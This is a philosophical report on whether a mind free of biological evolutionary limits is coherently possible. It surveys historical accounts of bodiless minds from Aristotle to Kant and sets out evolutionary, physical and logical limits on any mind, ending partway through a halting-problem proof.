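# Pure intelligence: whether a mind free of biological evolutionary limits is coherently possible

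## What is meant by a pure intelligence?

A pure intelligence is a mind imagined without the limits, drives and bodily needs that natural selection gave to human and animal minds. The idea belongs mainly to the philosophy of mind but also comes up in the theory of computation and in speculation about artificial or extraterrestrial minds. Writers disagree about what such a mind would be like, and some doubt that the phrase describes anything.

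One way to understand a pure intelligence is to imagine removing the biological limits of a human mind one at a time and ask what remains. A mathematician without hunger would not stop for lunch. Without fear, she would not worry about a rival's paper or a lump on her neck, and without ageing, she would have no last productive decade. Her neurons, which are slow compared with electronic circuits, could then be replaced with something faster. Her working memory, which holds a few items while she reasons about them, could be enlarged so that she could keep a whole proof in view.

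A mathematician freed of her biological limits might be the same mathematician, working faster and without interruption, or she might be a good deal less. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, an essay on the vocabulary of AI research, Bruiger (2018) points out that formal thought takes up a tiny fraction of conscious life and of the brain's activity. Most of that activity regulates the body, and our feelings, daydreams and many of our thoughts relate to the body's needs. Removing the mathematician's hunger and fear may therefore also remove whatever motivated her to work, while faster neurons and a larger memory seem to leave her interests unchanged. Because removing these limits has such different effects, a person could accept some of the removals as harmless while thinking that others destroy the mind they were meant to improve.

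### Natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to take after their parents in those respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs catch more prey, avoid starvation and leave long-legged cubs, so long legs spread through the population.

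Natural selection favours whatever helped past individuals to reproduce in the places where they lived, rather than good reasoning as such. A cleverer brain spreads only if its benefits for reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad rather than specialised abilities), Bruiger (2021) remarks that every living species is by definition smart enough for its current niche. It therefore makes sense to ask which features of human minds belong to thinking itself and which are left over from a particular evolutionary history.

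Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not mention genes or cells, and theorists have applied them outside biology. They have been applied to ideas that spread through a culture and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, to quantum mechanics. This makes "free of natural selection" a little less clear than it seems.

### Three senses of "pure"

In the *origin sense*, a mind is pure if natural selection did not produce it. In the *limits sense*, a mind is pure if it lacks the limits that natural selection left in human brains, such as slow signalling and a small working memory. In the *bare sense*, a mind is pure if it has only intelligence, with no body, drives, feelings, built-in assumptions or specialisation.

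A mind can be pure in one of these senses without being pure in the others. Suppose engineers build a robot from scratch, with a slow processor and a memory that holds two items at a time. It is pure in the origin sense because it has no ancestors, but not in the limits sense, because its speed and memory are worse than a human's. Now suppose doctors enlarge an ordinary woman's working memory, speed up her thinking and stop her ageing. Nobody can do this today, but the description contains no contradiction. She would be pure in the limits sense but not in the origin sense, because she is still a product of evolution. She may also love her children and hate the cold, in which case she would be far from pure in the bare sense.

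Bruiger presumes that every living creature arose through some kind of natural selection, so an alien could not be a pure intelligence in the origin sense. But an alien species might have evolved a far larger working memory than ours, which would free it from one of the human limits without any engineering. In the limits sense, then, purity is relative to the human brain and comes in degrees.

Being a pure intelligence in the bare sense does not imply being one in the limits sense either. A general reasoner with no body, feelings or preferences might run on hardware so poor that it loses track of an argument halfway through. If such a reasoner is possible, it is pure in the bare sense but still badly limited.

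The origin sense is the easiest of the three to satisfy, though its boundary is unclear. Programmers can breed software by copying programs, varying the copies and keeping the ones that score best, which resembles Lewontin's recipe. Bruiger denies that this is equivalent to natural evolution, because no physical individuals live, reproduce and die. He also suspects that an AI might need some form of selection in its past to become truly autonomous and general. If he is right, a mind could be free of *biological* evolution and still be shaped by another selection process. It is probably best to restrict the origin sense to biological evolution, although we then learn little about what a mind is like from knowing that it satisfies this sense. Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the bare sense.

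### Intelligence, mind and consciousness

In this report, intelligence means the capacity to learn, reason and reach goals across varied situations. Bruiger describes the common view in similar terms, as reasoning together with the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in unfamiliar situations. In his later paper, he quotes a similar definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". How to make any of these definitions exact is disputed.

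"Mind" is a looser term. Bruiger distinguishes its use for behaviour that an observer could in principle record, such as planning a route or answering a question, from its use for the experience that we know in our own case.

A thing is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that thing. A person with a severe toothache is intensely conscious but may be reasoning very little. The brain also does a good deal of clever processing without awareness. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without knowing how they do it. At first sight, then, intelligence and consciousness can vary separately. Bruiger, who is sceptical of disembodied intelligence, grants that a definition of intelligence need not involve experience, but he finds it unclear whether a machine could match the generality of human intelligence without being, in effect,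 an organism.

A pure intelligence, then, might or might not be conscious, so "mind" in the definition has to be read broadly, to cover any system with the relevant capacities. Someone may object that a thing that feels nothing is not a mind. If the objection is about how to use the word, it matters little, since we could say "intelligent system" instead. It is serious only if intelligence depends on feeling, so that nothing could reason well, or reason at all, without it.

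### An abstract capacity, or a feature of living things?

On one view, intelligence is an abstract capacity that evolution happened to produce on Earth, as it produced flight. Brains are one way of having it, and there may be many others.

People who hold this view often draw on the theory of computation, especially the universal Turing machine. Alan Turing described Turing machines in 1936. Each is an imaginary device with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, writes a symbol there, moves along the tape or stays put, and goes into its next state, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can read any other Turing machine's table from its own tape and reproduce what that machine does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines*, most computer scientists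 accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute anything computable. If the thesis is true, a single, fairly simple universal machine can compute everything that is computable.

A Turing machine is an idealised device with unlimited memory and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some functions it can compute might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. There are also well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. But the description of the machine does not mention a body, ancestors or desires, and if thinking is a kind of computation, it is hard to see why thinking as such should require them.

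That conditional is the contested part. An essay from the Long Now Foundation calls Turing's functional and computational view of the mind "far from universal" among those who study the question. On the rival view, people learned to talk about intelligence by watching humans and other animals cope with their lives, and the concept loses its meaning once we detach it from living things. Bruiger argues that we would then have no consistent basis for defining it.

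Defenders of abstract intelligence compare it to flight. Treating flight as separable from flapping wings allowed engineers to build aeroplanes, and these defenders hope for a similar success. Bruiger replies that birds and aeroplanes share not only aerodynamics but also a purpose, getting from one place to another, and that this purpose comes from creatures. The reply seems weak as a point about flight, because an engineer can define and measure lift without asking whether anyone wants to go anywhere. It is stronger against intelligence, because the usual definitions mention goals, and it is much less obvious that we can say what a goal is without mentioning a creature that has it. Defenders of the abstract view therefore need an account of goals that doesn't depend on creatures, as engineers have for lift.

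### Three questions and three kinds of possibility

"Could there be a pure intelligence?" combines three questions: whether the idea is well defined, whether it is consistent, and whether such a mind could exist. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, translated 2004), Leibniz distinguishes understanding a term from knowing that what it describes is possible. He complains of terms with no settled definition, such as Aristotle's "entelechy", which people use without knowing what would count as an instance. "Pure intelligence" is such a term until someone defines it. But even a clear definition may hide a contradiction. Leibniz's favourite example is "the fastest motion". If a wheel turned with the fastest motion and one spoke were extended beyond the rim, the spoke's tip would move faster than a nail on the rim,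 so the nail's motion would not be the fastest. He concludes that we can understand the phrase perfectly well without having an idea of anything possible.

In modern physics, there is a top speed, that of light, and the longer spoke cannot turn at the same rate if its tip would exceed that speed. The contradiction in the example was therefore between "the fastest motion" and an unstated assumption about wheels. The largest whole number is a safer illustration, since adding one to it gives a larger number. Anyone who claims to find a contradiction in the idea of a bodiless or unfeeling intelligence likewise needs to check whether it comes from the idea itself or from a further assumption about how minds have to work.

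Even a consistent idea may describe something that could not exist, and here philosophers separate several kinds of possibility.

Something is *conceptually possible* if it involves no contradiction. A married bachelor is conceptually impossible, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a flat earth, which is conceptually possible because nothing in our concepts rules it out.

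*Metaphysical possibility* concerns how things could really have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of gold with atomic number 78. Reasoning alone cannot rule it out, and chemists had to discover that gold has atomic number 79. On a widely held view, gold with atomic number 78 is metaphysically impossible because having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold. A metal with a different number would be some other metal, however closely it resembled gold. By contrast, a particle that travels faster than light is usually considered metaphysically possible, because the laws of nature could have been different.

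Something is *physically possible* if it is consistent with the actual laws of nature. A train travelling at 150 miles an hour is physically possible, but a particle travelling faster than light is not.

*The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2007, revised 2021) describes physical, metaphysical and logical possibility as nested. Whatever is physically possible is also metaphysically possible, and whatever is metaphysically possible is also logically possible, meaning free of contradiction, but the reverse does not hold.

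If thinking is by its nature something living things do, as gold is by its nature the element with 79 protons, then a lifeless thinker would be impossible under any laws of nature, even though reflection could uncover no contradiction in the idea. A machine that answered every question as well as we do would then be doing something else that resembled thought. Nobody has shown that thinking depends on life in this way, but a consistent description of a pure intelligence would not show that it doesn't. A mind with literally unlimited memory, by contrast, may be metaphysically possible but ruled out by physics.

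Not everyone accepts the nested picture. Mallozzi and colleagues report that David Chalmers takes logical and metaphysical possibility to coincide, while Sydney Shoemaker holds that metaphysical possibility coincides with physical possibility. If Chalmers is right, an ideally thorough check for coherence would settle whether a pure intelligence is metaphysically possible, whereas if Shoemaker is right, the answer depends on the laws of nature.

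Leibniz allows two ways to show that something is possible. We can find an actual instance, since whatever exists is possible. Or we can break the notion down into parts that we know to be possible and compatible with one another, and he thinks that understanding how to produce the thing is an especially useful way of doing this. The first way looks promising for pure intelligence in the origin sense, because a single designed system that clearly deserved to be called intelligent would be enough. In the bare sense, there is no example that all sides accept, so we have to rely on analysis, and Leibniz declined to say whether human beings can fully analyze any notion.

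## How did earlier philosophers describe minds without bodies?

Philosophers and theologians described minds without bodies long before anyone knew about natural selection. They believed in these minds for religious and astronomical reasons, and few people now accept all of those reasons, but the descriptions are still useful because they are so detailed. Anyone who describes a bodiless mind has to explain where its thoughts get their content when it has no eyes or ears, and what it wants, if anything. Many of the older accounts answer by appealing to God, and those that depend on this appeal are of limited help in judging whether a pure intelligence could exist in a world without God.

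### Minds that contemplate themselves

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues for a bodiless mind from the existence of motion. He thinks that motion has always existed and that only circular motion, like that of the heavens, can continue forever without a break. Something must keep the heavens turning. If that thing were merely capable of causing motion, it might fail to do so, and the motion would stop. Its nature must therefore be activity, with no unused capacities, and Aristotle concludes that it is immaterial and never changes. It moves the heavens by attracting them, as an object of love moves a lover.

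This unmoved mover's activity is thinking, and Aristotle asks what it thinks about. If it thought of nothing, it would be no better than a man asleep. If something else determined its thoughts, its excellence would depend on that thing. Some subjects would be absurd for the best of minds to think about, and any change of subject would be for the worse. Aristotle concludes that it always thinks about itself, and that its thinking is "a thinking of thinking".

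Such a thought may seem empty, since a woman who thinks only about her own thinking does not seem to be thinking about much. Aristotle himself raises a version of this worry when he notes that knowledge and perception always seem to be of something else and only incidentally of themselves. He replies that where no matter is involved, a thought and its object are the same. *The "Thinking of Thinking"*, a study of this passage, argues that the mover's object must have some intelligible content, which a self that only contemplated itself would not provide. This seems right, but it leaves open what the content is. If the mover understands the order of the universe, for example, we would like to know how it does so without perceiving anything.

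Aristotle's unmoved mover wants nothing, because it lacks nothing. But it does have affect, since Aristotle says its activity is pleasure and its life is always like the best life we enjoy for short periods, so it is not pure in the bare sense. It also fits badly with the usual definitions of intelligence, because it never learns, has no goals left to reach and is always in the same situation.

Aristotle assigns a bodiless mind to move each of the heavenly spheres that astronomers used to explain the motions of the planets. He counts 55 of these movers, or 47 if he leaves out some extra motions of the sun and moon. Physicists no longer think that planets need movers, since a moving body keeps moving unless something interferes with it. This removes Aristotle's reason for believing in these minds, but it does not show that his description of them is contradictory.

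Avicenna, a Persian philosopher and physician who died in 1037, kept the celestial minds but expanded what they think about. In his system, God gives rise to a first intelligence, which thinks of God, of itself as necessary because of God, and of itself as something that could not have existed on its own. These three thoughts produce a second intelligence, as well as the soul and body of the outermost heavenly sphere. The second intelligence produces a third in a similar way, and so on down to the tenth, the Active Intellect, which supplies human minds with general concepts once they are ready to receive them.

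Avicenna's intelligences get the content of their thought by understanding themselves and their causes, so they need no senses. This is a better answer than Aristotle's, but it works only if there is a first cause that is worth understanding and from which the rest of the world follows. Without God, the first intelligence would have neither its origin nor the main object of its thought.

### How an angel knows things

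The most thorough account of a bodiless mind is in Aquinas's thirteenth-century *The Summa Theologica* (translated 1947), which has several chapters, called questions, on the nature and knowledge of angels. In question 50, *The Substance of Angels Considered Absolutely*, Aquinas argues that such minds must exist. He reasons that God creates things through intellect and will, so a perfect universe would include creatures that resemble God in having an intellect. Understanding cannot be the activity of a body, because every body is confined to a particular place and time. He concludes that a perfect universe contains some creatures without bodies.

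Aquinas supports the second step of this argument, which does not depend on religion, by considering what we understand. A mathematician who understands triangles grasps the form that all triangles share, apart from the chalk of any particular triangle. Aquinas infers that the act of understanding is immaterial too, and so is anything that has understanding as its nature. This inference seems doubtful, because the printed word "triangle" applies to every triangle even though its ink is in one place. Aquinas could reply that ink means something only because minds read it, but even if that is true, it does not follow that those minds are immaterial.

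Aquinas argues that no two angels can belong to the same species, because angels have no matter. Two sparrows share a form and differ in the matter that makes them up, so without matter nothing would make them two. He compares this to whiteness, which is many only because there are many white things. He therefore holds that every angel is its own species, even though he thinks there are vastly more angels than material things. A similar puzzle arises about what would distinguish two minds that had nothing except intelligence and shared all the same thoughts. They could be distinguished by the hardware they depend on, but this answer isn't available for Aquinas's angels, which don't depend on matter.

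According to Aquinas, God knows everything by knowing himself, but an angel has a limited, particular nature and could not learn about horses or planets just by examining itself. It needs what he calls intelligible species, which are forms in the mind, each a likeness through which the angel knows things. Humans acquire such forms from objects through the senses and imagination. Angels have no imagination, and Aquinas thinks nothing else could turn a material object into something the intellect can grasp, so God gives angels their forms together with their nature. Distance does not affect an angel's knowledge, and an angel moves in order to act somewhere, not to find out what is there.

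Aquinas holds that higher angels understand more through fewer forms. God knows everything through one, and the closer an angel is to God, the fewer it needs. Aquinas finds a faint parallel among people, some of whom need a teacher to explain every case, while others understand a great deal from a little. *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, a later commentary, compares the higher angel to a sage who grasps a branch of knowledge in a few simple principles. Similarly, one astronomer might memorise the path of each planet, while another knows a law of gravitation that covers all of them.

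The second astronomer still has to calculate the paths from the law, but an angel would not. In question 58, *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas says that angels see at once everything that follows from what they naturally know, much as we see an object and its image together in a mirror. Humans reason from premise to conclusion, he says, because their "intellectual light" is feeble. An angel can understand a syllogism but never learns anything from one. It also doesn't form judgments by attaching a predicate to a subject, because when it grasps what a horse is, it already grasps everything that the nature of a horse includes or excludes.

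Even so, Aquinas's angels have limits. An angel can think at one time about everything that falls under a single form, but not about things that fall under different ones. Apart from what it sees in God, it knows some things without currently considering them. It has no hunger, senses or slow inference, but it still has something like a limit on attention. That limit exists because the angel is finite and needs several forms, not because of its ancestry. Aquinas also denies that angels can foresee future events except through their causes, or look directly into another person's thoughts.

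Aquinas argues that angels cannot be wrong about the natures of things, because they grasp these directly. But some facts depend on God's free decisions, and a demon, which is a fallen angel, can be wrong about those. It may see a dead man and wrongly suppose that he will not rise again. A similar difficulty arises outside theology, since someone could know everything about the nature of water without knowing how much of it is in a particular bucket. Aquinas holds that the forms God provides represent individual things as well as kinds, so an angel can know about particular things without observing them. This means that God has to supply even more of what the angel knows.

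Angels also have a will, and Aquinas thinks that they naturally love God more than themselves. According to Catholic Treasury Network's summary of his question on the angelic will, they have none of the appetites that depend on the senses, such as desire for a pleasant thing or daring in the face of danger. If this description is consistent, a mind could have purposes without hunger or fear. An angel would still not be pure in the bare sense. Besides a will and the happiness of seeing God, it has an enormous stock of built-in knowledge, which makes it very unlike a general reasoner that starts with no assumptions.

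The account depends on God most for this stock of knowledge. An angel's forms match the world because God made both. If we remove God and leave everything else, the match becomes a coincidence. Natural selection can explain some such matches in animals, such as when a newly hatched turtle heads for the sea, but a mind that is pure in the origin sense has no history of natural selection. Some other well-informed maker could supply the forms, but we would then want to know how that maker got its own knowledge.

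It is also unclear whether an angel does what we do when we think. *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas* describes a reading on which minds with and without bodies engage in the same activity. On that reading, an angel is like the mathematician who lost her biological limits, but has far fewer limits than she does. Aquinas encourages the comparison by treating reasoning as a weakness. But a mind that never infers or discovers anything lacks most of what we would recognise as thinking, so I hesitate to treat it as a better version of a human mind.

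### Separating the human mind from its body

Another approach starts from the human mind and looks for a part of it that does not need a body. Avicenna, in *Selections on the Floating Man*, modern translations of passages that he wrote around 1027, asks what a person would know if he had never perceived anything. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a man comes into existence all at once, fully grown and with no past to remember.
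2. He floats in a void. He sees and hears nothing, and his limbs are spread apart so that they do not touch one another.
3. He would not know that he had limbs or any other organs.
4. He would nevertheless know that he himself existed.
5. "What is itself the unknown is not the known."
6. So the self that he knows is not his body.

Closer to Truth's *Avicenna's Flying Man and Self-Present Soul* notes that scholars disagree about what the argument is meant to establish. If it is meant to prove that the self is not the body, the fifth step looks like a mistake. A woman may know that her neighbour exists without knowing that there is a burglar in her street, even though her neighbour is the burglar. Similarly, the floating man might be a body without knowing it.

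*The Thought Experimental Method* offers a reading that avoids this mistake, based on Avicenna's claim elsewhere that anyone who understands and considers an essence will be clear about all the properties that constitute it. If having a body were part of the floating man's essence, he would notice it when he considered himself. The argument then depends on whether he grasps his own essence or only the fact that he exists. People knew about gold for thousands of years before chemists discovered its atomic number, and we may likewise know ourselves without knowing our essence.

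The fourth step is open to doubt too. A man who had never perceived anything might have no thoughts at all, including the thought that he exists. Even if he has that thought, Avicenna gives him nothing else to think about and mentions nothing he wants. His mental life is much poorer than an angel's, or than that of the "pure thinkers" David Chalmers has described more recently. He also still has a brain, so the story is about a mind unaware of its body, not a mind without one. The story does not need God, though, since it makes no difference how the man came to be there.

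Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (translated 1996), looks to understanding for the part of the mind that is separable from the body. When he imagines a triangle, he understands that it has three sides and also sees them in his mind's eye. He understands a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, just as well, but he cannot picture its sides that way. Any picture he formed would serve equally well for a figure with ten thousand. He can either understand a pentagon or imagine it, and imagining it takes what another translation calls a "special effort of mind."

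A calculation shows the difference between understanding a shape and imagining it. The angles of a polygon with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, so those of a chiliagon, which has 1,000 sides, add up to 179,640 degrees. A mental picture would not help anyone reach that number. In the *Sixth Meditation*, Descartes suggests that the mind imagines by applying itself to a body that is present to it. He thinks he could remain the same thinking thing without this power, but not without his understanding.

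Descartes is right that we can think about things we cannot picture, but this does not show that we can think without a body. The calculation above uses symbols that we learned by seeing or hearing them, and we may need a brain to handle symbols just as much as to form images. Descartes says the content of pure understanding comes from ideas that God placed in us. He also argues that his mind could exist without a body because he can clearly conceive of it without one, and God could bring about whatever he clearly conceives. Philosophers still dispute whether the step from conceivable to possible can be justified without God. A separated mind would keep its will but not hunger or thirst, which come from being joined to a body.

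Leibniz agreed that minds are not material. He thought nobody could explain perception by describing parts that push against one another. Yet he held that every created mind has a body and only God has none, and he criticised the followers of Descartes for thinking that souls could be entirely separate from bodies.

His reason has to do with what makes a mind finite. On his view, every created mind perceives the whole universe, but most of it only confusedly. It perceives its own body and whatever closely affects that body most distinctly, and this gives it a point of view. A mind that perceived everything with perfect clarity would be God. Each created mind also has an inner tendency to pass from one perception to the next, which Leibniz calls appetition, so none is entirely without striving.

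Much of this depends on Leibniz's wider system, in which God arranges minds and bodies in advance so that they agree. But he identifies a real problem for bodiless minds. A finite mind knows some things better than others, and something has to explain which ones. A body with a location would explain it, as would the selection of forms that God gives to one of Aquinas's angels. Leibniz's argument therefore gives some support to the idea that a finite mind needs a standpoint, though it does not follow that the standpoint has to be a living body.

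### An understanding that creates its own objects

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant considers a mind that would not need a standpoint, because nothing outside it would have to supply its objects. He argues that human knowledge combines general concepts with what he calls intuitions, which present particular things and come to us through the senses. The concept of an oak applies to every oak, but we have to look to find out whether there is one in the garden and how many leaves it has. Kant calls this kind of understanding discursive, meaning that it goes from the general to the particular and depends on experience for the details.

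Kant's intuitive understanding would not have to wait for the senses to supply its objects. It would grasp a whole first and see how the parts depended on it, so nothing about the parts would look accidental. All its objects would be actual. Kant argues that we separate the possible from the actual because we can have a concept of something that does not exist, and can also encounter something for which we have no concept yet. A mind without this division could not think that an existing thing might not have existed, or wonder whether a pure intelligence was possible.

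A mind with an intuitive understanding would also have trouble wanting anything, because a goal is usually something not yet actual, and such a mind has no thoughts about what is not actual. Kant makes a related point about morality. Human beings experience moral laws as commands because they often fail to do what they ought to do. For a rational being without sensibility, there would be no difference between what ought to happen and what does happen. A mind that seems superior to ours would therefore have no use for the ability to compare alternatives and choose among them, which is part of what we call intelligence.

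Kant introduces this mind to explain how we think about living things. He holds that we cannot understand even a blade of grass through mechanical laws alone and have to think of it as if someone had designed it. A different kind of understanding might not need the idea of design, so the need may come from our minds rather than from the grass. He also calls it absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain a blade of grass without appealing to intention. Many biologists would say Darwin did roughly that some seventy years later. If they are right, Kant mistook a gap in the science of his time for a permanent limit on human thought, which is a reason for caution about similar claims today.

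The idea of an intuitive understanding does not require God to exist, and Kant is careful not to assert that God does. But it is hard to see what other than a creator could have such an understanding. A finite mind in a world it had not made would have to learn about that world somehow, so its objects would come from outside it, as ours do. The intuitive understanding is therefore a poor model for most of the pure intelligences that people have in mind, which are supposed to live in the same universe as we do.

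Kant also claims much less for his idea than Aristotle or Aquinas did for theirs. He says he does not have to prove that such an intellect is possible, only that the contrast with our own understanding leads us to the idea and that the idea contains no contradiction. He describes the intuitive understanding only "negatively", as one that is not discursive. A negative description is easy to keep consistent because it commits us to so little. We can speak without contradiction of a colour unlike any that humans can see, but this tells us almost nothing about the colour. For Kant, we can think of anything that involves no contradiction, but to know that it is really possible we would need some connection to experience, and we never encounter a mind of this kind in experience.

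## Which human limits could such a mind escape, and which bind every mind?

Aquinas's angels escape slow thinking and the effects of distance only because they have no bodies and God supplies their knowledge. Today, most people who imagine a pure intelligence picture one that runs on physical parts in our universe. Such a mind could escape the many human limits that come from the materials and circumstances of our ancestors' evolution. Other limits follow from physics or logic, and a mind would face them whatever its history.

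### Limits that come from our evolutionary history

A human brain uses far less power than a supercomputer. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts the whole brain at about 12 watts, while *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* puts the cortex alone at about 20 watts. These figures can't both be right, since the cortex is only part of the brain. On either figure, the supercomputer Frontier, which draws 21 million watts, uses as much power as a million brains or more.

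An animal has to find food for its brain. A brain that used 200 watts would burn over 4,000 kilocalories a day, which is more than most adults eat. A machine can draw its power from the electricity grid instead, so it could use far more than we do. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that large brains enjoy some economies of scale, but that the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks diminishing returns are very likely as brains get bigger.

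Signals in the brain are slow. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) used electrodes surgically placed on the brain surface of 74 people with epilepsy to stimulate one spot and time the response at another. In adults, signals travelled along the long fibres between brain areas at about 3 to 6 metres per second, roughly twice as fast as in children. The delay fell to about 25 milliseconds after the age of 30.

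Evolution has produced much faster nerve fibres elsewhere. In macaques, the fibres that run from the main motor area towards the spinal cord have a median speed of 47 metres per second, and some reach 94, according to *Axon diameters and conduction velocities in the macaque pyramidal tract*. But van Blooijs and colleagues explain that speed rises roughly in proportion to a fibre's thickness, and a skull has room for only a few thick fibres, so an animal can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Light travels about 50 million times faster than the quickest of the long fibres in their study, and signals in electronic circuits can reach a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

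Psychologists' estimates of human working memory capacity range from about four items to about seven. The trade-off that keeps this number so low is less clear. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) remarks in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that each computer in an animal's brain makes the animal clumsier and increases the food it needs, so the burden of a larger working memory may have outweighed its benefits for our ancestors. People can get round the limit with pencil and paper, which suggests that it is not essential to thinking.

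We also have little time to learn. The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths points out in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that people must learn everything they know from much less than a million hours of experience. Someone who lives to 80 and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 467,000 hours. The usual evolutionary explanation of ageing is that accidents, predators and disease killed most of our ancestors before they grew old, so natural selection did little to remove harms that appear late in life. It could even favour a gene that caused such harms if the gene helped people have more children when they were young. A machine with replaceable parts would not face this trade-off.

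Griffiths argues that limits like these explain many of our abilities. He groups them into limits on time, computing power and communication. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, so we use inductive biases to learn from a few. Because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, we break hard problems into easier ones. Communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so we have teaching, writing and language.

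Machines can lack all of these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. He also gives the example of a Rubik's cube, which the fastest human solvers finish in around 50 moves by aiming for intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A computer can look up a solution of at most 20 moves in an enormous table, without any intermediate goals.

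If Griffiths is right, removing a limit could also remove an ability that people developed to cope with it. A mathematician who could hold a whole proof in mind might never divide it into lemmas, and minds that copied their knowledge directly might never develop a language. These gaps would not make a mind less intelligent if it could reach the same results without the missing abilities. A longer life would also change how a mind learns, because exploring the world is more valuable to a mind with longer to use what it learns. A mind that did not age could reasonably spend centuries on something like childhood.

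In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles (2024) claims that once a species has language and culture, shared ideas replace genes in holding its groups together, and natural selection stops favouring cleverer individuals. He concludes that any intelligent aliens will have an average IQ of around 100. This seems doubtful, because heritable differences in intelligence could still affect how many children people have, which is all that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require. Even if Miles is right, his limit applies only to minds that evolved naturally, so engineers could still build something cleverer.

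### Limits that come from physics

Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat a computer must give off when it erases information. For each bit, the minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, the information about the old value has to go somewhere, such as into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

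The bound applies only when a computer discards information. A NOT operation, which swaps 0 and 1, loses nothing, because we can work out the input from the output. An AND operation loses information, because it gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers could do any computation using only steps that lose no information, so in principle thinking need not give off any heat. In practice, a machine makes errors and has to erase them, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* describes computing without heat loss as unlikely at useful speeds.

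Estimates of how close brains come to Landauer's bound differ enormously. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements on blowflies, whose visual systems use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, more than ten million times the minimum. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates from a mathematical model that the human brain needs at least 2.37 watts to do its work. Since the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, it would already be 79% efficient.

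In the second estimate, each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage counts as information that replaces, and so erases, what was there before. At body temperature, 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing roughly eight billion bits a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which seems far too many for cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. The blowfly figure is therefore probably a better guide to the energy that useful information requires, although a fly's eye is very different from human reasoning. If so, a mind could in principle do what we do with much less power.

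Lloyd also calculates how fast a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could run. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, so the computer can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*², which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The number of states available to the matter limits its memory to about 10³¹ bits.

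These figures assume that all of the computer's mass is available as energy and that its designers have perfect control over it. Its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit by a factor of a thousand if the computer performs many operations in parallel, and by a factor of a billion if it performs them one after another. All of these limits are so high that they would hardly constrain a mind that was only much faster than ours.

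A mind can also gain computing power by growing, but signals then take longer to cross it. Suppose a mind fills a sphere as wide as the Earth. According to *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, light would take 2/15 of a second to go round the planet. Dividing by π gives about 42 milliseconds for light to pass straight through the centre. This is less than twice the 25-millisecond delay along the long fibres of an adult brain, which cover only about 10 centimetres.

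An Earth-sized mind whose parts were as slow as neurons would therefore be almost as well connected as we are. But if its parts worked a million times faster than neurons, it could do nearly 12 hours of human thinking in the 42 milliseconds a signal would need, at minimum, to cross it. One side of the mind would wait what seemed like almost a day for a reply from the other. For its delays to be as short relative to its thinking speed as ours are, the mind would have to shrink to about 7.5 metres across, the distance light travels in 25 billionths of a second.

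Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, concludes that faster minds have to be smaller or avoid long-distance communication. Gravity also limits their size. He estimates that a solid diamond sphere would collapse if its radius were more than about 9,760 kilometres, roughly one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but would also double communication delays. These trade-offs assume that nothing travels faster than light. A mind that was both very large and very fast might be more like a society of separate thinkers who communicated only occasionally.

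### Limits that come from logic

Some limits would remain even if a mind had unlimited speed and memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to say, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A short argument shows that no program can solve it:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. We could then write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if we gave it its own text as input.
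3. D then does the opposite. It runs forever if the other program would stop, and it stops if the other program would run forever.
4. If we give D its own text, it stops if it runs forever and runs forever if it stops.
5. This is a contradiction, so there is no such program as H.

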